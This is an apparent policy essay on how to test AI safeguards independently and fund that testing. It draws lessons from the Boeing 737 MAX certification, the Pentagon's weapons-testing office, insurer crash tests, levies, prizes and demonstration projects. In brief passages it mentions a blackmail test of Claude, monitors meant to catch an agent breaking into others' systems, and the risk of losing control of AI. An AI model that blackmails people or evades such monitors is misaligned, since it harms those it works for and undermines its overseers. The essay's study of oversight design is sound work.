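*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how warnings failed to reach the regulator. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee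 found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, an authorised representative asked colleagues at Boeing what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, but didn't raise the concern with the FAA. Boeing didn't properly address the problem, which later caused both 737 MAX crashes.

The four people who knew about the simulator test had the same employer and similar reasons to stay quiet, so they offered much less protection than four unconnected people would have. If each had independently had an even chance of reporting the test, there would have been only a 6% chance that none of them did. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39% of those who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

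The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that some of the representatives' failures to inform the FAA broke no rules. This matters because following the rules didn't ensure that the regulator was informed. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reached a similar conclusion. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The report also found that the structure of Boeing's unit didn't ensure that its members were adequately independent.

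Although some blamed delegation, an official panel of outside experts argued against dismantling it and called it a significant contributor to the world's safest aviation system, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The long safety record supports the panel's view, but it mostly covers designs that changed less than the MAX did.

Some of the pressure would also have remained if the FAA had taken the work back from Boeing. The House report says that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's urging. Before letting the MAX fly again, the FAA used simulators to test pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. According to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation, Boeing inappropriately influenced those tests, even though the government paid the testers.

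Penalties for interference have been small. A Boeing employee pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX to keep delivery on schedule, although the representative had already concluded that the plane didn't meet the standards. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) reports that this was one of hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024 for which Boeing paid $3.1 million in all. That was the maximum the FAA could impose, and a small fraction of the price of one airliner.

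The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued them in alternate weeks for some aircraft. After eight months, the two sets of inspections had produced comparable findings about production quality, so the agency returned the job to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). Boeing had strong reason to be careful because it knew the regulator was comparing the results, but a comparison like this is still much better evidence than a promise of independence.

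The result also shows that delegation is most likely to work when a second inspector can check the first one's answer, as when an inspector signs off a finished aircraft by comparing it with an approved design. Certifying MCAS was less suited to delegation because somebody had to notice that the assumptions behind a new design were wrong and tell people who didn't want to hear it.

### The Pentagon's separate testing office

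Weapons go through two kinds of test. Developmental testing checks whether a weapon meets its technical specifications, and engineers usually run it while they are still designing the weapon. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use the weapon successfully in realistic combat conditions, or, as POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* puts it, whether it "will actually be useful in combat". For example, a rifle that fires accurately on a range may jam when a soldier drags it through mud.

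The armed services used to oversee both kinds of test on weapons they were trying to buy. After scandals including malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the law made the office independent of the services and had it report directly to the defence secretary and Congress. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms them, so the team that develops a weapon can't pick a lenient tester.

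The office approves plans for operational tests, sees the data and reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon worked. A major programme normally needs that report before it can go into full production. But the office has no veto, and the defence secretary can buy a weapon that did badly. In early 2020 the office judged the accuracy of the gun on the Air Force's version of the F-35 fighter unacceptable. A year later it reported that the new electromagnetic catapults on the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* had averaged 181 launches between serious failures, when the requirement was 4,166. The military already had both the fighter and the carrier, but Congress and the public were able to learn about the faults.

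In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote in a memo that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order cut the staff by about 74% and the budget by almost 80%.

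A year later, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff took on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. They thought the cuts increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. The office also lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped the contract with the company that held the data.

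| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts, adding up GAO's breakdown by area | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |
| Programmes per civilian post | 3.0 | 5.8, then 3.8 if the list stayed the same |

Other accounts of the same audit, including the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, give 126 civilian posts before the cuts, presumably because the breakdown leaves some out. By that count, the number of posts fell even more steeply.

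The office then ended public access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, moving them on 30 July 2026 to a network that only people with military credentials can use. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026), the Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. This concern is reasonable for some details, but the law already lets the office classify a report if it also sends Congress an unclassified version. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that the law requires the office to publish those annual reports online.

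The law gave the office an independently chosen director, a right to information and a duty to publish, but the department whose weapons it tested kept control of its budget and website. No public evidence shows that Hegseth cut the office because of a particular finding. But the cuts show that a tester can lose much of its independence without any change in the law.

Weapons developers can also avoid scrutiny by changing a programme's category. Only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route were on the office's oversight list in February 2026, and its staff told GAO they feared the services might choose this route to avoid certain tests. An AI developer could similarly avoid scrutiny by calling a new model a minor update.

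### Crash tests that insurers pay for

American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes ratings. Its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, collects claims data from insurers that cover most of the country's private cars. The funders want accurate results because an insurer that misjudges a car's safety will either charge too little and lose money or charge too much and lose the customer.

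The institute doesn't need a carmaker's permission because it can buy a car from a dealer like anyone else. It also tests the same product that customers drive, rather than one the manufacturer has prepared for testing.

Claims data let the insurers check whether success in a test carries over to the road. Antilock brakes did well on test tracks in the 1980s, but in the 1990s the claims data showed no reduction in crashes for cars that had them. Researchers at the institute found more fatal single-vehicle crashes among these cars, and nobody fully explained why. The institute's own frontal crash test matched real results better. In real frontal crashes, drivers of cars rated good were 46% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor.

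Carmakers have still found ways to do well on a test without making the whole car safer. In 2012 the institute introduced a crash test in which only the driver's-side front corner hits a barrier, and many manufacturers strengthened that corner. When the institute later tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, only one would have earned a good rating on that side too. The institute then added a passenger-side test. Training Claude on dilemmas like Anthropic's blackmail test produced a similarly narrow improvement.

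Insurers have their own bias. Car insurers pay for crashes but not for safety equipment, so they may favour equipment that costs drivers more than it saves. An AI insurer would similarly have reason to favour strict filters, because it would pay for missed attacks while its customers' users dealt with the false alarms. Its tests might therefore measure how often filters miss attacks more carefully than how often they block harmless questions.

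AI insurers also lack the kind of data that car insurers get from millions of broadly similar accidents and from car models that stay on the road for years. If one in 1,000 customers of an AI service makes a claim each year, showing that a new safeguard halves this rate takes about 47,000 customer-years with the safeguard and as many without it. If the developer replaces the model every six weeks, an insurer would need more than 400,000 customers in each group to collect that much data before the model changed.

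Claims would also often arrive together, because a fault in one widely used model could affect every customer on the same day, whereas a storm or a pile-up affects only some drivers. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, which suggests they doubted they could price the risk.

Policy limits further weaken insurers' incentive to fund tests for the worst harms. If a policy pays at most $100 million, a developer with a 1% chance of causing $100 million in damage costs the insurer $1 million on average, and so does a developer with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion. The insurer has no financial reason to pay for a test that could tell the two apart. Insurer-funded testing should work best for frequent, moderate harms such as deleted files, leaked data and unauthorised payments, once enough businesses hold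 policies that cover them.

### Terms for testing AI safety methods

Access is the hardest of the four features to secure for AI. Assessors can copy the crash testers to some extent by opening ordinary paid accounts without telling the developers, then sending the same attacks and harmless questions to several companies' filters. Developers couldn't give those accounts special treatment, but they might close them for breaking the terms of service, so assessors would need a promise or a law that protects good-faith testing. With secret accounts, assessors could compare public filters fairly, but they couldn't measure false alarms on real customers' traffic or test models that a company uses only internally.

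For those measurements, the developer's own staff will probably have to do some of the work, as Boeing's staff do for the FAA. They could confirm that the filter in service is the version the assessor tested, or run an agreed grader on private conversations, because another person can check both results. The assessor should choose the sample and interpret the results. The staff also need an explicit duty to report adverse findings directly to the assessor, and protection from being fired for it. Without these, a developer could follow every written rule and still leave its assessor as uninformed as the FAA was about MCAS.

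Alternating inspections are also worth copying. A developer's reviewers and outside reviewers could each judge a random half of the same sample of answers, with the outsiders working inside the company to protect privacy. Comparing their results would measure the developer's bias with a modest amount of work. If outsiders would find failures in 5% of the answers and the developer's reviewers in only 3%, about 1,500 answers in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference.

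Developers' money threatens independence less than it seems to, provided they must pay whatever the result and somebody else assigns the assessor. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would separate both payment and the choice of assessor from the developer in this way, but neither change would give the assessor access to live traffic. Public funding needs protection too. A testing body with a budget fixed for several years and its own copy of the data would be harder to weaken during an assessment than the Pentagon's office was.

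Evidence from drug reviews suggests caution about deadlines like those in OpenAI's plan and the American AI Security Act, which would let developers release a model when time runs out, even if its review is unfinished. If the review period began when a developer submitted its first documents, the developer could gain by supplying the rest slowly. Starting the period only after the assessor has everything it needs would remove that advantage, though a rushed assessor could still miss something.

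Publication terms should be set before anyone knows the result. The contract could set a date for releasing the error rates, even if details that would help an attacker have to wait. An outside archive should hold a copy of the results so that neither the developer nor a government can later remove them from the public record.

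## Who should bear the cost

Charging developers a fee that doesn't depend on the test result can protect a tester's independence, but someone still has to decide how large it should be and whether only developers should pay it. Customers, taxpayers and donors could also contribute, and people outside the industry already suffer some of the harm when a test goes wrong.

### What validation at scale costs

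Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Filtering all of that customer usage would have cost roughly $24 million over the six months with the current filters, which add about 1% to compute, or about $560 million with the 2025 version, which added 23.7%. A shadow deployment on all traffic needs as much computing power as real use, but running it on a sample costs less.

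Validation also needs people to build the tests, attack the safeguards and judge the results, and many of them could be improving products instead. Anthropic calls its safety efforts "resource-intensive" in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public. The company also says it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

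Deploying and testing safety methods can degrade service for customers, and this loss never appears on an invoice. When a filter blocks a chemist's question, the chemist loses time or goes to another supplier. A randomised rollout deliberately gives some customers a method that may turn out worse than the old one.

Delay is probably more expensive than any of these. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so six weeks of sales come to about $7.8 billion. If postponing a new model by six weeks lost the company 5% of those sales, it would lose about $390 million, about 16 times what the current filters would cost for half a year. The 5% is a guess, but the estimate shows why a company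 might readily pay for a better filter and still resist a longer trial.

The last cost is harm from the trial itself. Users bear some of it, and so do outsiders such as Hugging Face.

### Why a developer may spend too little

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives three reasons to expect companies to neglect work on large-scale risks. Competition rewards developers for putting resources into overtaking rivals. Usefulness is easier to measure than risk, so progress on risk is less visible to managers. And a developer may collect much of the value its systems create while bearing a smaller share of the damage from a catastrophe.

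Anthropic's prospectus supports the first reason. The company warns investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't adopt them. thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

A further problem is that developers can benefit from trials they didn't pay for. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and would show five developers how to avoid a mistake that costs each of them $20 million. The result is worth $100 million to the industry, but no single company would pay $50 million to save $20 million. If all five split the bill, each pays $10 million and comes out ahead. But each would do even better by letting the other four pay and then reading the results. Keeping the results secret would stop rivals from getting them free, but the trial would then be worth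 only $20 million to the company that ran it, so nobody would run it.

The main argument on the other side is that safeguards also help sell products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models refuse dangerous requests, and it also makes them better at summarising text. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI, but that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. Companies sometimes accept large costs without an obvious return. Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by pointing to its very strict biology filters and the delayed release of Mythos, among other steps. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these steps were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases.

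Guest and colleagues accept that companies have good reason to pay for much of this work. They conclude that public money should go to the work that reduces risk most relative to how much more useful it makes the product, because otherwise it may only replace money developers would have spent anyway. They didn't try to measure how much of the risk falls on outsiders, so they can show where underfunding is likely but not how large it is. By their test, a developer should pay to find out whether a filter annoys customers, while public money would achieve more by testing whether a monitor can catch an agent that breaks into other people's systems.

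Paying for better safeguards can leave society worse off by making a harmful release profitable, a problem Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million and give customers another $100 million in benefits, and the developer would bear a fifth of any harm. If the expected harm is $1 billion, the developer's share is $200 million, so it won't release the model. A new safeguard that cuts the expected harm to $400 million also cuts the developer's share to $80 million, so the release becomes profitable. Society would then be $200 million worse off than without the release, because the expected harm is twice the total benefit. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest licensing, under which a regulator could block a deployment that is safe enough for the developer but not for society. Without that power, a government that subsidises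 validation could make a release that is bad for society more attractive to the developer.

### Customers or capability research

A developer that decides to spend more on safety still has to take the computing power from something else. The economist Li Gan compares the two main candidates. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's compute into three shares:

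$$x+s+i=1$$

Here $x$ is the share for capability research, which makes models more powerful, $s$ is the share for safety research, and $i$ is the share for serving customers. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating the work of programmers to outperforming the best human experts. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator may not take more than a fixed amount of service away from customers or delay any advance by more than 12 months.

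Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately but leaves AI progress on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each more dangerous model arrives, but also prolongs people's exposure to existing models. Customers still lose something in this case, because they wait longer for better models and for the extra compute they could have once capability research finishes and frees up its chips.

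Gan starts with 50% of compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, then lets the regulator cut customers' services by 11.5% over the period. If customers pay for everything, safety can rise to 14.8% of compute and customers keep 35.2%. From there, moving a little more compute into safety reduces the danger by 25% more if it comes from capability research. Whether that is worth it depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use at the end:

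- If customers can use all of them, their share rises to 95%. Delaying that day is expensive, and taking compute from research costs customers 68% more in lost services than taking it from them directly. Customers should then pay.
- If customers can't use any of them, their share stays at 45%. Taking compute from research costs them 6% less, so research should pay too.

Customers are a cheaper source of extra safety compute than capability research if the customer share after the research is finished exceeds 63.5%, the break-even point.

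Who should give up the chips also depends on how much compute goes to research today. When research already has most of the chips, losing a few slows it only slightly. In Gan's calculations, once research has more than 64% of compute, the chips should come from research no matter how many chips customers could use later. Anthropic appears to be past that point, since paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for everything else.

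"Everything else" includes free users and Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, so the true research share is lower. Tom's Hardware estimates that, without free users, training, research and internal use took at least 66%. If everyday internal use took more than about two of those points, research could be below 64%. The share also changes quickly. The figure comparable to the 73% was 62% for 2025, and Gan cites estimates that OpenAI's share fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts therefore point towards capability research, but only narrowly.

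Some of Gan's most striking results depend on assumed levels of risk. The model takes both its starting 75% chance of catastrophe and the effectiveness of safety research from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Steady customer-funded safety work lowers the risk to 58%, and doing more of the work early lowers it to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, early work lowers it to 14%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. The 63.5% threshold is the same for both starting risks, but it depends on other assumptions. It falls to 43% if customers value extra service almost as much as the service they already have. If extra service quickly loses its value, the threshold rises above 100%, and research should always pay.

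Gan's model treats safety research as a single activity, so it can't show how much of that research should go into trials at scale. But Gan's advice to start early fits staged validation, since a developer can use what it learns from an early trial on every later AI model.

### What each way of raising money requires

Whoever pays, someone must specify in advance what the money is for. Some arrangements need only a definition of safety work, while others need a test of whether the work succeeded.

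| Arrangement | Who pays | What has to be defined | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of budgets | Each developer | Which work counts as safety | Developers can relabel other work |
| Levy | All developers or chip buyers | What to tax | Somebody else must spend the money well |
| Donations | Philanthropists and companies | Little, unless the donor insists | Donors can stop or have interests of their own |
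| Prize | Entrants first, then the sponsor | A test that picks the winner | Few entrants can afford a large trial |
| Purchase commitment | Buyers, on delivery | A specification for the product | A new model can make it obsolete |

### Pledging a share of the budget

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Anthropic is far below that, with about 6% of its research compute going to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. If that week was typical and Tom's Hardware's estimate of the company's research compute is right, 6% would be roughly $360 million over half a year, and a third would be about $2 billion.

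OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to that problem.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Tech Brew reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

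The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI also wrote that it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work toward the 20%. The promise covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

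A pledge that outsiders can check needs a fixed denominator, a timetable and rules for what counts. The rules are the hardest to set, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. When work advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so its 6% is a conservative figure. A company facing a legal minimum of a third would have a strong incentive to count such work as safety work. Anthropic also relied on best-effort labels for a single week, and it manages its compute as one pool without assessing each use separately, according to Gan.

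Publications are a less reliable measure of a developer's safety spending than its financial accounts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that safety's share of Anthropic's published research had fallen sharply, but acknowledged that the company's capability teams may have started publishing more. Even a perfectly measured share of spending wouldn't guarantee any validation, since a developer could spend the whole third on early research.

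### Levies and donations

A levy would deal with the problem of shared knowledge more directly, because no developer could leave its rivals to pay. Like the user fees that fund drug reviews, it could be compulsory and independent of any test result. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should pay for safety research. A 1% levy on Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending would have raised about $90 million in the first half of 2026, nine times the annual budget of the American government's AI testing centre.

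The choice of what to tax also affects who pays. A levy on all chips raises the cost of both serving customers and doing research, while a levy on large training runs falls mainly on capability research, which, judging by Anthropic's accounts, is where the money should come from. Either levy could push some computing abroad. The government would also have to avoid spending the revenue on something else.

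Donations could soon be larger than any likely levy. Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The company has also issued nearly 847 million shares to its public benefit subsidiary. They would be worth about $63 billion at the assumed listing price of $74. Mint does not mention any of the founders' or the subsidiary's shares being reserved for AI safety.

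Philanthropists can pay for work that no customer wants, without first agreeing on a definition of success. But this money would come from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic, one of the companies that testers need to examine. A damaging report on Claude could lower Anthropic's share price and shrink the fund that paid for the report. Selling the shares early and giving control of the money to an independent board would reduce this conflict of interest. Donations also tend to support research more than trials, as the Alignment Project's grants do.

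### Prizes and purchase commitments

A prize pays only for success, so it suits problems where a solution is easy to recognise but nobody knows who will find it. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a long desert course. No vehicle got far. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and a Stanford team won $2 million. The judges only had to see which vehicle crossed the line first within the rules.

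AI safety as a whole has no such endpoint. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem of superintelligence would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. That standard is reasonable for a scientific field but poor for awarding a prize, because experts who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether someone has removed it.

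Narrower goals are easier to define. A sponsor could offer a prize for a filter that misses fewer than 5% of a secret set of attacks, flags fewer than one harmless exchange in 2,000 and adds no more than 1% to compute. The sponsor would need to keep changing the attacks, and a developer would have to run the finalists on its own traffic to measure the false alarm rate. Without these steps, the prize would probably go to the method that best fitted the test set.

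Paying people to break a safeguard, as Anthropic did with its reward for a universal jailbreak, is easier still because success is easier to recognise. One successful attack proves that a filter has a flaw, but if nobody succeeds, that may only mean the reward was too small.

Prizes are also a poor way to fund large trials, because entrants have to pay for the work before they know whether they will win. A team with a 10% chance of winning $10 million can justify spending only about $1 million. That could pay for a new probe design but not for months of testing with thousands of users.

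An advance purchase commitment instead creates a market for a product that meets a specification. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received the extra money only for vaccines that met set standards and that countries wanted. More than 150 million children had been vaccinated by 2020. But suitable vaccines were already close to approval when the programme began, so the programme is stronger evidence that such a commitment can expand supply than that it can produce an invention.

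Governments and large companies that buy AI agents could promise to pay for independent monitoring tools that meet published targets for detection rate, false positive rate and running cost. This could work for runtime safeguards that are nearly ready. The contract would have to require and fund a new test whenever the underlying model changed. Buyers would find it much harder to write a specification for trained behaviour, because nobody can yet measure whether a model that behaves well in tests will do so everywhere else.

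### Whether there is a funding gap

Advocates of public demonstrations often describe a "valley of death" between research, which governments fund, and finished products, which companies fund. In *Between Invention and Innovation* (2002), a study for the US Commerce Department, the physicist Lewis Branscomb and the economist Philip Auerswald estimated that between 2% and 14% of American spending on research and development in 1998, or $5 billion to $36 billion, went to this stage, in which inventions become products ready for the market. They considered the market for such funding inefficient, partly because inventors and investors know different things and find it hard to trust each other. But instead of a valley of death, they preferred to call it a "Darwinian sea", in which many ideas compete and some deserve to fail.

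An estimate whose upper end is seven times its lower end can't establish a funding shortage. Even an exact figure for what people spent wouldn't show how much spending would have been worthwhile.

Randolph Beard and three colleagues were more sceptical in *A Valley of Death in the Innovation Sequence* (2009). In their model, private investors look ahead and don't pay for early research if they expect nobody to finance the next stage. A purely private system therefore wouldn't leave promising inventions without money for development. This funding gap appears when governments, for reasons other than profit, pay for early research without considering who will pay for what follows. More spending on early research would then widen the gap.

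Both accounts help explain AI safety. There is little sign of a valley inside a large developer. Anthropic, for example, paid for both its first classifiers and the second research project that made them affordable. An outside researcher with a grant faces the gap that Beard and colleagues describe, because the funder has paid for an idea but has not arranged any traffic to test it on.

### What happened after public demonstrations

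Governments have often tried to bridge the gap by splitting the cost of a demonstration with industry. The company's contribution is meant to show that the company expects the technology to be useful, and the public contribution pays for knowledge that others can share.

The Clinch River reactor in Tennessee shows how cost-sharing terms can fail. In the early 1970s, American electricity companies agreed to contribute about $257 million to this demonstration fast breeder reactor. The estimated total cost rose from about $700 million to more than $3 billion, but the companies' contribution barely changed, so taxpayers covered almost all of the increase. Congress stopped the project in 1983, before the reactor was built.

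The US Department of Energy chose different terms in 2020 for two new reactor designs, from TerraPower and X-energy. It agreed to pay up to half the cost, about $3.2 billion over seven years, so it shares any overrun with the companies until that money runs out, and they bear the rest. Both projects are late. TerraPower postponed its Wyoming plant by at least two years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut off the only commercial supplier of its fuel. Neither reactor had produced electricity by late 2026, so nobody can yet judge whether the demonstrations worked. Amazon is one of the customers that haven't waited for the results. It invested in X-energy in 2024 and plans to buy power from its reactors, mainly because data centres need so much electricity.

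Carbon capture projects, which were meant to trap carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and store it underground, have a longer and worse record. In a 2021 audit, GAO found that the Department of Energy had spent about $1.1 billion on 11 of them.

| Type of plant | Projects | Public spending | Entered operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power | 8 | $684 million | 1 |
| Industrial | 3 | $438 million | 2 |

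Petra Nova in Texas, the only one of the coal projects that operated, sold its captured carbon dioxide for use in oil wells. It shut down its capture equipment in 2020, when low oil prices made capture uneconomic, and restarted it in 2023. Most of the other coal projects failed because they couldn't make enough money, which a technical trial could not have fixed.

GAO also blamed the department's management. Officials had rushed the negotiations, completing some in under three months when they could take up to a year. Senior leaders then instructed them to keep supporting projects that had missed required milestones. The department spent $472 million on planning and design for four plants that were never built, almost $300 million more than it had budgeted for that phase. A written stopping rule offers little protection if the people who announced a project can overrule it.

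A demonstration in Ann Arbor, Michigan, succeeded technically but did not lead to adoption. From 2012 the University of Michigan equipped about 2,800 cars, buses and lorries with radios that broadcast their position and speed, so that vehicles could warn drivers of a likely collision. The US Department of Transportation paid most of the cost. The organisers recruited many drivers from the same part of the city, so equipped vehicles met often enough to produce useful data. A shortage of such encounters had limited the early TCAS trials.

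In January 2017 the regulator judged the results good enough to propose requiring the radios in all new cars. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission gave more than half of the reserved radio frequencies to Wi-Fi and ended support for the type of radio used in the pilot. The regulator withdrew its proposal in 2023. Few carmakers had installed the radios voluntarily, because the first buyers would have gained almost nothing until other drivers had them too.

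Airlines, by contrast, adopted TCAS because Congress required it, even though the evidence at the time was weaker. Adoption depended more on the law and on who benefited than on the quality of the trial. Like the Ann Arbor radios, a shared system for identifying AI agents is of little use to the first developer that joins. A public trial of this kind of method would be a poor investment unless the government was prepared to require the method or the main developers had agreed beforehand to adopt it if it worked. A cheaper and more accurate filter needs no such agreement, since each developer benefits from it immediately.

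Developers and the government could therefore split the cost of an AI safety method according to who benefits. The developer would pay to build and run the method and cover the cost of false alarms, as it would for any product feature. Public money, preferably from a levy, would pay for the comparison group, outside reviewers, tests of harm to third parties and publication of the results, which a company has little reason to fund. The government would pay its share one stage at a time, as a percentage of actual costs up to a limit, and an official who hadn't chosen the project would decide whether it had earned the next payment.
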